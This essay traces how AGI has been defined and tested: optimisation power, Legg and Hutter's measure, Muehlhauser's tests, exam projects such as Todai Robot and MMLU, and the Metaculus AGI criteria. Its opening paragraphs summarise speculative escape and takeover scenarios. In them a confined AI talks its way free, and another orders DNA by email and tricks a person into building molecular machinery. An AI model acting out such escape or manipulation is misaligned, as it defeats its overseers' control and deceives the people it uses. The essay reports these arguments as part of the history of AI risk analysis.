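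A machine with such goals would still need a way to achieve them. Vinge thought physical confinement would fail, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Yudkowsky gave a more technical example in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). An AI learns to predict how proteins fold, designs molecules that do a particular job and emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then pays someone to mix the contents of the vials, or tricks them into doing it, and uses the result to build more advanced molecular machinery. This speculative story assumes that the AI can do original science, turn it into engineering, plan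 several steps ahead and act through people it has never met.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In chapter 6 he breaks this down into six "superpowers": amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system would not need all six at first, because it could use one to acquire others. For instance, a system that was good at programming could use that skill to improve itself and then learn to manipulate people. In chapter 2, Bostrom also argued that the capacity to learn would have to be part of a general intelligence's core design rather than added later.

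### Intelligence as optimisation

In two blog posts of October 2008, Yudkowsky tried to say what all these abilities had in common. He proposed that intelligence is a kind of optimisation, which means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. To measure optimisation power, one lists all the possible outcomes, counts those at least as good as the one the system achieved, and asks how small a share of the total they are. If *N* is the number of possible outcomes and *n* the number at least as good, then

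optimisation power = log₂(*N*/*n*) bits

Suppose there are 1,024 ways to arrange some parts and only four work as well as the arrangement a machine has found. Its optimisation power is log₂(1024/4), or 8 bits, and a random choice has a 1 in 256 chance of doing as well. The result does not depend on whether the machine found the arrangement the way a person would. The formula is hard to apply outside such toy cases because someone has to know what the machine prefers and how to count the alternatives.

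Natural selection and chess programs are also optimisers in this sense, so Yudkowsky added two conditions. The optimisation must be *efficient*, which excludes a system that succeeds only by using vast amounts of time or computing power, and it must be *cross-domain*. Bees can't build dams and beavers can't build hives, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

This view also led Yudkowsky to treat human intelligence as a small interval on a much longer scale. He thought the difference between a village idiot and Einstein was slight compared with that between Einstein and a superintelligence, a comparison Bostrom repeated. Exam designers, by contrast, choose questions that spread people's marks out, so a small interval on Yudkowsky's scale may take up the entire range of marks.

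### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most exact definition from this period came from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

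For Legg and Hutter, an agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will come up heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter used rewards because a tester can't assume that a machine understands instructions, just as a trainer can't assume that a dog does.

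The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that pay out a total reward of at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
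- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

The weights give most of the credit for performance in simple environments. This follows Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial can produce the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted an agent that made the simpler assumption to do well on average.

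A made-up case with three environments shows how the measure works. In the first, a version of one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward each time its action differs from its previous one. In the second, it earns a reward for adding numbers correctly. The third is chess. If their complexities are 2, 3 and 6 bits (the real figures would be much larger), their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. The first of three agents, the imitator, behaves as an ordinary person would, including losing attention and making arithmetic mistakes. The second, the quick learner, spots simple rules at once and adds instantly, but it plays poor chess and can't hold a conversation. The third, a chess program, plays chess perfectly but does nothing else.

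| Agent | Alternating game (weight 1/4) | Sums (weight 1/8) | Chess (weight 1/64) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitator | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.281 |
| Quick learner | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.378 |
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.016 |

The imitator scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.4/64, or about 0.281. The quick learner scores higher, although any interrogator in a Turing test would quickly recognize it as a machine. The wrong answer to the addition problem in Turing's specimen dialogue could help a machine seem human, but here it would reduce the machine's reward. If an environment that rewards an agent for convincing a judge that it is human were added, the imitator would do well in it, but this would add very little to its score because a program that describes a human judge would be extremely long.

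The chess program comes last for the same reason that Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a very crude learner. That learner keeps a table of what it has seen and done, and usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward. It can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can exploit none outside chess.

The measure also gives higher scores to agents that plan. In another of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb and earn more than five times as much over those two steps.

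### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accepted this and called their formula a definition rather than a practical test. They compared it with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter thought it better to define the concept as cleanly as possible and then keep looking for better tests. On this approach, researchers can replace a test that machines have learned to beat without changing the definition.

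The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, and changing the language can alter the weights enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple, but conceded that there was no elegant solution. Others reject the weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) praises the attempt as conscientious but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason to give simple environments more weight. Without that extra weight, the formula has no obvious way to combine infinitely many environments into one score.

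Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, is a scale on which a system can have a moderate score. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined mathematically and that nobody could ever run. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, call the definition "not feasible" because no system with finite resources could be strong in every environment that a computer can simulate. Legg and Hutter did not require such strength. However, an operational definition needs a score at which AGI begins, and Υ doesn't have one.

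Legg and Hutter also disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether efficiency should count towards intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, nobody would call it the more intelligent of the two just because its brain was smaller. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, criticize such an abstract definition for neglecting limited resources but value it for not tying intelligence to human likeness. The disagreement matters for arguments about danger because a machine that needed all the world's computers to match one engineer might score well on Υ but could not start Good's intelligence explosion.

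### Muehlhauser's four tests

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He had often heard the complaint that AGI was too ill-defined to discuss, and he replied in MIRI's *What is AGI?* that people often do useful work on things before they can define them precisely. His short definition of general intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization", taken from Yudkowsky's work. He added that people also associate general intelligence with the ability to transfer learning from one domain to another.

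Muehlhauser explained the idea with an imaginary counterexample he called "Kludge AI", a single system that combined the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, which is also true of many people. With more hardware, its scores on different tasks might even rise together, much as people's scores on different mental tests tend to go together. He still denied it would have general intelligence, because it would not necessarily be able to solve a fairly arbitrary problem in a fairly arbitrary setting, or use what it had learned in one field in another. Legg and Hutter had likewise argued that a machine could get a respectable score on an IQ test with a collection of programs written for the usual types of question, and be almost useless at anything else.

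He found the idea hard to turn into a test and offered four possibilities, in what he took to be increasing order of difficulty:

1. **The Turing test**, in the version for the $100,000 Loebner Prize. The final rules did not yet exist, but he expected a program to have to fool half the judges in 30 minutes of free conversation, and to interpret sound and images.
2. **The coffee test.** A robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee. It has to find the machine and the coffee and learn what the buttons do. Ben Goertzel and colleagues had proposed this in 2012, after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot.
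3. **The robot college student test**, also from Goertzel. A robot enrols at a human university, takes classes in the same way as the other students and gets its degree.
4. **The employment test**, from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. AI programs must be able to do economically important jobs.

Muehlhauser's list runs from easiest to hardest, starting with conversation, though he hedged the order with words such as "apparent" and "probably". The coffee test also requires a body that can work in an unfamiliar place, and the college test adds several years of learning. Nilsson had proposed the employment test as a replacement for Turing's. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his 2005 summary, which says that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". He first required programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, then required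 only the capability to automate them, partly because many of those jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had.

Muehlhauser preferred the employment test. To make it more definite, he suggested drawing up a standard list of important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. He admitted that this was a bit unfair, since he doubted that any one person could pass them all. But an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them with a lifetime of training for each, and an AGI ought to be able to train itself much faster. The test would thus measure the ability to learn as well as existing skill. Nilsson had wanted to test machines on work, but Muehlhauser's version was again a set of exams. It has the weakness of any exam designed for people, since a machine might pass the driving exam without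 being able to drive a lorry for a year.

A test based on jobs must also specify which period's jobs count. The notes for the online *Superintelligence Reading Group* point out that almost everyone used to work in farming, so if replacing most people in their jobs were enough for human-level AI, farm machinery might have achieved it long ago. They also point out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than people at many of them.

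Muehlhauser did not expect his choice to last. He recalled a 1958 claim by Allen Newell and his colleagues that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Computers had since surpassed the best human players, but AGI still seemed several decades away. Self-driving cars gave him another reason for humility. He thought that in the 1960s he might well have taken a car as capable as Google's for a sign that AGI had arrived, since it has to act on its own, at speed, in a complex and uncertain world. But Google's engineers had used "cheats" that he might not have imagined, such as mapping almost every road in the country in great detail beforehand.

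Muehlhauser wrote that Nilsson's working definition would do for now, but that he expected to pick a new one at some time in the next 20 years, as AGI drew nearer, because engineers might find a way to pass Nilsson's test that did not require general intelligence. This bears on the charge that people move the goalposts, since he announced the likely change in advance. But he did not say what kind of failure would justify a change, so an outsider could not easily tell whether a later definition corrected a bad test or merely avoided an unwelcome result.

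### Where they accepted conversation or chess

Good was the most willing of these writers to accept the older signs of intelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he reported without criticism that Turing had defined thinking as the ability to answer questions by teleprinter as a human would, and he thought Turing's paper had disposed of many philosophical objections. Three main sections of his 1965 essay have "meaning" in their titles, because he believed that an intelligent machine would have to represent meaning in some physical form. As late as 1976, he wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" machine ultraintelligence. He was wrong by his own standard, because Deep Blue played chess at that level but could not design anything.

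Newell and his colleagues were more careful than the famous sentence suggests. They added that a machine might play chess well through some trick as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, which would explain little about the mind. They therefore allowed that chess might not be a sufficient test of intelligence, but they thought this unlikely because they saw no sign of such a trick.

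Legg and Hutter criticised the Turing test as a test of "humanness", but they took seriously a related test proposed by the computer scientist Matthew Mahoney, which measured how far a program could compress text. A program can compress text well only if it can predict what comes next, so one that compressed dialogue extremely well would also know what a person was likely to say, and could pass a Turing test. At the time, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people's predictions corresponded to about 1 bit. Hutter had launched a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, but he and Legg noted that it was unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. The same doubt applies to language models, which are trained largely to predict the next word.

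Bostrom went further in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, writing that anyone who created an AI that understood natural language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood already have one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be a very short step away. This is the old claim that language is AI-complete, though Bostrom's main argument concerns strategy and technology. Conversation also has a practical role in the stories about danger. Vinge's prisoner escapes by giving advice, Yudkowsky's AI has to win someone's help by email, and Bostrom includes social manipulation in his list of superpowers. These scenarios require a machine to be persuasive, which it could be without passing for human.

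### The capabilities they assumed

Five capabilities recur in these arguments, though none of the writers proposed them together as a test and not every argument needs all five. Good's intelligence explosion requires research and self-improvement, for example, but could begin with a machine that acts only when its owners tell it to. Omohundro's chess robot needs foresight and the freedom to act, and would be concerning even if it made no scientific discoveries.

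| Capability | What a machine without it could not do | Where the writers assume it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new domains | Go beyond the tasks its makers prepared it for | Legg and Hutter's range of environments; Yudkowsky's "cross-domain" condition; Bostrom on learning as part of the core design |
| Long-range planning | Give up something now to gain resources or freedom later | Vinge's prisoner; Omohundro's system that looks ahead; Bostrom's "strategising" |
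| Autonomous action | Carry out a plan that nobody ordered | Omohundro's definition of an AI; Yudkowsky's protein scenario |
| Scientific and engineering research | Invent new technology, including better computers | Good's machine that designs machines; Yudkowsky's protein scenario; Bostrom's "technology research" |
| Self-improvement | Get from roughly human ability to far beyond it without waiting for human engineers | Good's intelligence explosion; Yudkowsky's seed AI; Omohundro's drives; Bostrom's "intelligence amplification" |

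## School and university exams as tests for machines, 2003–2020

Goertzel's robot college student and Muehlhauser's list of vocational exams were thought experiments. Other researchers gave programs real exam papers. They had practical reasons to prefer exams to conversation. Outsiders write the questions, so a program's makers can't pick tasks that suit it. A marking scheme gives a score that doesn't depend on how readily a judge forgives bad grammar. Thousands of people take the same paper, so the program's score can be compared directly with theirs. A university entrance exam also covers history, physics and languages, so it has some of the breadth that Turing wanted from conversation.

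### Psychometric AI

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) proposed defining the whole field by tests. Psychologists already had a working account of intelligence in the tests they used to measure it. "Psychometric AI" would be the attempt to build machines that perform at least solidly on every established and validated test of mental ability, including IQ tests and tests of creativity, such as one that asks for unusual uses of a tin can. Allen Newell had similarly proposed in 1973 building a single program to take a standard intelligence test.

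Bringsjord and Schimanski thought exams made a better engineering goal than the Turing test. Any topic can come up in conversation, so a team hardly knows where to start, while an exam is already divided into parts. They started their robot, PERI, on a part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale in which the candidate arranges blocks to match a picture. PERI could work out any pattern of this kind in under a second and then build it with a mechanical arm.

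They also expected a machine that passed established tests to be able to do many other things as a "welcome side-effect". PERI's success doesn't support this, because it came from a procedure for dividing up block patterns that didn't help with the test's general-knowledge questions. Their harder goal was for PERI to pass tests it had never seen. Later exam projects used new questions, but mostly on syllabuses the builders had studied in advance.

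### Project Halo

In the early 2000s, three teams took an exam that Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid for as the pilot for Project Halo. The UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group wrote in *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, its account of the exam, that "every research field should periodically take a test". Allen's long-term aim was a "Digital Aristotle" that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and explain its answers. The pilot covered 70 pages of a textbook for Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, a college-level course that Americans take in high school.

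The teams had four months to write the contents of those pages as rules in a logical language. Their programs answered questions by deduction. One rule might be that strong bases are strong electrolytes, and another that a strong electrolyte separates completely into ions in water. Given that sodium hydroxide is a strong base, the program could calculate the concentration of ions in a sodium hydroxide solution and print the steps as an explanation.

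Three chemistry professors marked the three systems' answers to 100 new questions. Each system got more than 40% of the marks for correctness from most of the professors. Vulcan estimated that the best system would have earned a 3 on AP's five-point scale if it had covered the whole syllabus equally well, compared with an average of 2.82 for human candidates.

However, the programs received the exam questions already translated into their logical languages. The teams spent two weeks on the translations, and a committee checked that they contained no hints. The organisers had also chosen chemistry partly because its questions, unlike those in physics, did not require the programs to understand diagrams. Even so, all three programs failed to explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. They had the relevant knowledge but no method for comparing the two uses of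 the number.

Encoding the textbook cost each team about $10,000 a page. *Project Halo Update* (2010) describes AURA, a later system that let experts in physics, chemistry and biology enter knowledge themselves. AURA reduced the need for specialist programmers, but people still had to supply knowledge one subject at a time.

### The Todai Robot

Japan's National Institute of Informatics began a more ambitious project in 2011. It aimed for a high score on the national multiple-choice university entrance test by 2016 and a pass in the University of Tokyo's own exam by 2021. The "Todai Robot", named after the university's nickname, was mostly software. The project's leader, the mathematician Noriko Arai, told ACM ByteCast (2023) that she had written a book predicting that computers would replace half of white-collar jobs by 2030, but that few Japanese readers had taken it seriously. She wanted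 an exam result to show the public the danger, and did not propose it as a definition of general intelligence.

Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's sub-directors, explained the choice of exam in NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013). Entrance exams have less clearly defined rules than chess or quiz shows, but they rely less on common sense than primary-school exams do. He gave the example of working out how many days a factory needs to build 12 cars if it builds three a day. A child sees at once what to divide by what, but an integral would be far easier for a computer that doesn't know what a factory is. The order of difficulty therefore differed between machines and people, which is a reason to doubt that equal marks indicate equal ability.

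Different teams worked on each subject, and the project counted the best team's mark as the robot's. The results below are for a mock version of the national test and come from the National Institute of Informatics' *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016). A "deviation value" is 50 + 10 × (mark − average mark)/standard deviation, so 50 is average and 60 is one standard deviation above it.

| Subject | Mark | Deviation value |
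|---|---|---|
| World history | 77/100 | 66.3 |
| Physics | 62/100 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics IA | 70/100 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB | 59/100 | 55.5 |
| Japanese history | 52/100 | 52.9 |
| English, written | 95/200 | 50.5 |
| Japanese | 96/200 | 49.7 |
| English, listening | 14/50 | 36.2 |
| **Total** | **525/950** | **57.1** |

If the marks followed a bell curve, a deviation value of 57.1 would put the robot in about the top quarter of candidates. It had an 80% or better chance of admission to at least one course at 535 of Japan's 756 universities. Only 23 of the 535 were national or public.

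The total also depended partly on human work. People made corrections while converting the mathematics questions into a form the machine could process. Without those corrections, the programs scored 43 in each mathematics paper, which would have cut the total to 482. People converted all the physics questions by hand. Excluding the physics marks as well would have cut the total to 420, below the national average.

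The robot did best on a mock version of Todai's own mathematics paper for science students. It answered four of the six questions completely, with no human help, and scored 80 out of 120, when the average student scored 30.8. Fujitsu (2016), whose laboratory worked on the program, explains that the program translated the text into formulas and then applied quantifier elimination. For example, if a question asks for which values of *c* the equation *x*² + 4*x* + *c* = 0 has a real solution, the program restates this as "there is a real number *x* such that *x*² + 4*x* + *c* = 0", then uses algebra to remove *x*, leaving the condition *c* ≤ 4. The method covers a wide range of exam mathematics and works quite differently from how most students think.

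In world history, the robot wrote essays by finding sentences in textbooks and Wikipedia, arranging them and polishing the result. *The Limits of AI*, an article on the Japanese site nippon.com, describes the essays as better than most students'. This is consistent with the 2015 mock exam, in which the robot got 9 out of 26 for the long essay and the average student got 4.3. But in 2016 it got 3 out of 20, below the average of 4.6.

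English was the clearest case of a program reaching its limit. Higashinaka (2017) reports in *英語問題への挑戦から分かった技術的課題* that the robot scored 95 out of 200 in both 2014 and 2016. It answered grammar and vocabulary questions by putting each option into the gap and choosing the sentence that a statistical model of English rated most likely. This method got 85.7% of such questions right, and a similar one got 96.2% right when the task was to put jumbled words in order. When choosing the missing line in a conversation from four options, the robot was right 45% of the time. It had correctly answered nine of 15 past questions about the content of a long passage, but it got all five wrong in the 2016 mock exam. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, did little better than chance on the conversations, and Higashinaka thought the team had too little data to train them.

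In November 2016 the project gave up trying to get its robot into Todai. Arai had concluded that more work along the same lines would not enable the robot to understand what it read. Her slides for a later talk, *ＡＩ時代を生きるための『読解力』とは*, illustrate the problem with a quiz question about a planet that shares its name with Mozart's last symphony. A program can search for "Mozart", "last" and "symphony" and find "Jupiter" without reading anything in the ordinary sense. Arai wondered how such a machine could beat so many students, and began testing students' reading.

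Arai's diagnosis fitted the methods of 2016, but the plateau in English scores ended in 2019, when researchers applied newer language models to that year's national English test. Univ Journal reports that the score on the same test rose from 154 to 185 out of 200. By 2023 Arai thought ChatGPT, combined with her project's mathematics program, could probably pass the Todai exam.

### Aristo

Paul Allen also founded the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. A team there led by Peter Clark, who had worked on Project Halo, built Aristo, a program that took New York State's school science exams. A typical question asks which piece of equipment would best separate iron filings from black pepper, with a magnet, filter paper, a balance and a voltmeter as the choices. In 2016, the institute ran a public contest on grade 8 science questions, for pupils aged about 13 or 14, and the best entry scored 59.3%.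 In 2019, Aristo scored more than 90% on the grade 8 exam and more than 83% on the grade 12 exam.

These scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Clark and his colleagues called the result a milestone but not a full solution to answering questions. Aristo combined several methods, including searching for relevant sentences and reasoning over simple facts, but most of the late improvement came from language models. Other companies had already trained these models on large amounts of general text, and Clark's team trained them further on science questions. Aristo could therefore draw on knowledge its models had learned from text that nobody had prepared for the exam, whereas Halo's engineers had written out their chemistry by hand.

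### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, thought the Turing test encouraged programmers to deceive judges. In 2011 he proposed a short multiple-choice exam instead, which he hoped nobody could pass with tricks. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had published an example of the kind of question it used in 1972. As in the sentence about Booth and Lincoln, changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to:

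- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **big**. (The trophy is too big.)
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **small**. (The suitcase is too small.)

A person gets both sentences right by imagining putting one object inside the other. A program that has only counted how often words occur together has little basis for choosing, because trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. If it picks "trophy" whatever the last word is, it gets one sentence right and the other wrong, scoring 50% on the pair.

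The designers had to avoid giving clues by accident. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" would make a bad question, because pills can't be pregnant, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern argued in 2012 that a machine that answered well-chosen questions correctly would show behaviour that people would call thinking in a human. The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a program that came close to human accuracy. At the only contest, in 2016, the best entry got 58%.

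The method that eventually worked resembled the Todai team's approach to grammar. A program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and a language model calculates which sentence is more probable. In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google used this method to score 63.7% on a standard set of 273 questions.

In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems written by people paid online. The researchers removed problems that a simple program could solve from patterns in the wording. The best model got 79.1% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people. The same model, trained on WinoGrande, got 90.1% on the original 273 questions.

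In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and two colleagues accepted that machines had passed the test but denied that they had acquired common sense. Two of the five had helped write the 2012 paper, so they could appear to be changing the standard after machines had met it, but some evidence supported them. Paul Trichelair and colleagues had found that people could guess the answers to 37 of the 273 questions from word associations. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, and under that rule popular models without special training did no better than chance.

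These findings give reason to doubt that the particular models researchers tested understood the sentences, but they don't show that a language model never could. Levesque had assumed that statistics about text would not be enough to pass. When a program that learned from such statistics did pass, critics could conclude either that the test was flawed or that the statistics contained more knowledge of the world than he had expected, but they could not determine which from the score alone.

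### MMLU

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) in September 2020. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from freely available sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and graduate school admission. Because the questions were freely available, there was later concern that models had been trained on them, a problem known as contamination.

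The main change from earlier projects was how a system prepared for the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that a model had already learned what it needed from internet text, much as people learn mostly by reading and listening. They did not supply a large set of practice questions for each subject. In the main test of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, they showed it five sample questions with answers before asking a new one. They tested the same model on all 57 subjects, without a team to build a physics simulator or write down the laws of chemistry.

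| Test-taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| People recruited online, without special expertise | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, a model trained on other question-answering tasks | 48.9% |
| Estimated expert level | 89.8% |

Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to 25%. The largest version scored 43.9%, but some of that would have been luck. If a candidate knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 43.9% then corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers, and the online volunteers' score to knowing about 13%. This correction is rough, because a candidate who can rule out one or two options will guess better than chance.

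Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that a model would need extensive world knowledge and problem-solving ability to score highly, but not that a high score would amount to general intelligence. They presented the test mainly as a way to find weaknesses. GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and its confidence was a poor predictor of whether it was right. It could state the order of operations in arithmetic but did not apply it consistently.

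MMLU was easy to use as a general measure because anyone could give the same questions to any new language model and compare the averages. But a single average hides the uneven results that interested MMLU's designers, and two models with the same score may be good at quite different subjects. The designers also did not set a pass mark. They estimated the expert level of 89.8% by combining the scores of top human candidates, where available, with educated guesses for the other subjects. No one person had achieved that score across all 57 tests.

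## Forecasting questions that defined AGI by a list of tests, 2020–2026

MMLU's designers could publish their exam without saying what score would amount to general intelligence, but forecasters need a definition. A prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030 can be judged only if everyone knows beforehand what counts as AGI. From 2020, writers of forecasting questions defined AGI as a machine that had passed every test on a list of conversation tests and exams.

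The best-known of these questions are on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The site combines their predictions into a community forecast, whose median is the date by which the community thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. When the event happens, the question "resolves" and the site scores everyone's predictions for accuracy.

### One list under two names

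Question 3479 has been open since 18 January 2020. Its author, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, now asks about "weakly general AI", but that was not the original wording. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, defines "an artificial general intelligence" as a single unified software system that meets four criteria, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human":

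1. It can reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. The exam must date from about 2015 to 2020, the system must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
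4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means the same system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing the game. Anthony wanted to rule out a set of specialised programs joined together, which Muehlhauser had called "Kludge AI".

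The new name was in use by January 2023, when Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2023) repeated it. The full text of the question also circulated in March 2023 as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). It has the same four tests as before, including the limit of ten SAT exams, but no longer includes a short passage in which Anthony said that AGI is hard to define precisely and that his list "sets an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question, about machines matching humans in an adversarial test.

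Neither version explains the new name. The older question was probably renamed to distinguish it from a stricter one about "the first general AI system", which Metaculus opened in August 2020. Anthony had also considered his list a fairly low bar from the beginning, so "weakly general" may only have moved his caveat into the title.

The new title did not make the test any harder, but a system that met all four criteria would now be called only a weak version of AGI, rather than the first AGI. The complaint about moving goalposts is reasonable here, although the title changed well before any machine had a serious claim to have met the criteria.

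### Which criteria have machines met?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. His tally combines results from three different OpenAI models, but the question asks for one model that passes every test. A newer model can presumably do what its predecessors did, but the unified-system rule is there to prevent separate results from being added together.

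The best evidence on the Turing test is a 2025 experiment in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute games. It is hard to say whether this was a test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", because no program ever won that medal. It is also hard to say what would count as passing "reliably". One forecaster pointed out that a judge could identify a chatbot by asking it to break its maker's terms of service, since a person might well play along but the chatbot would refuse. The chatbot would then fail because of how its makers had trained it to behave, even if it could imitate a human perfectly well.

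The tally credits GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas but gives no score, so the credit is doubtful. The choice of question set matters a lot. The best model of 2019 would have passed on the original questions but not on WinoGrande, which Anthony names as an example of a robust version. The strongest models of 2026 would very likely score at least 90% on either set. But both sets have been public for years, so a high score could partly reflect models having trained on the questions.

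The SAT pass mark, the 75th percentile, corresponded to a score of 600 in 2016, and anyone can check whether a model reached it. The limit on training data is much harder to satisfy, because companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text and seldom disclose exactly what it contains. A model trained on most of the published SAT exams would break the rule even if it had learned nothing useful from them.

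Forecasters disagreed about whether to enforce this limit. One suggested avoiding contamination by using an SAT exam written after the model's training data was collected, though such an exam would fall outside the years that the question specifies. Another replied that he would be very upset to lose a prediction because somebody had relaxed a rule that was there "in black and white". He added that needing so much data was a sign that a system was not very general. The limit can therefore be read as a guard against cheating or as a requirement to learn from few examples, and a new exam would satisfy only the first reading.

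The remaining test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a pyramid, collects keys and avoids traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. By 2015, programs had learned to play many other Atari games well, but they struggled with those that required planning towards intermediate goals. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when a machine would outperform professional game testers on every Atari game without game-specific knowledge. AI Impacts' *Atari early* concludes that a later result probably met this milestone. However, the milestone set no limit on practice, whereas Anthony's criterion allows less than 100 hours.

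*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, the year GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games, appeared. These were again two separate systems, and Agent57 could not have answered an SAT question. The article also reports that Operator, an OpenAI agent that works a computer by looking at the screen, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours when tested on several games.

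More recent models are better at games. In September 2026 the enthusiast CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play the puzzle game *Portal* from start to finish. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the model used 3,336 tool calls, and the game paused while the model computed its next move. It received its character's position as well as screenshots. A similar run of *Montezuma's Revenge* would not meet Anthony's criterion, which allows only what is on the screen and the ordinary controls. CozyBlaze said the run was not a benchmark, but the result makes it more plausible that a current model could meet the Atari criterion if somebody set up the test properly.

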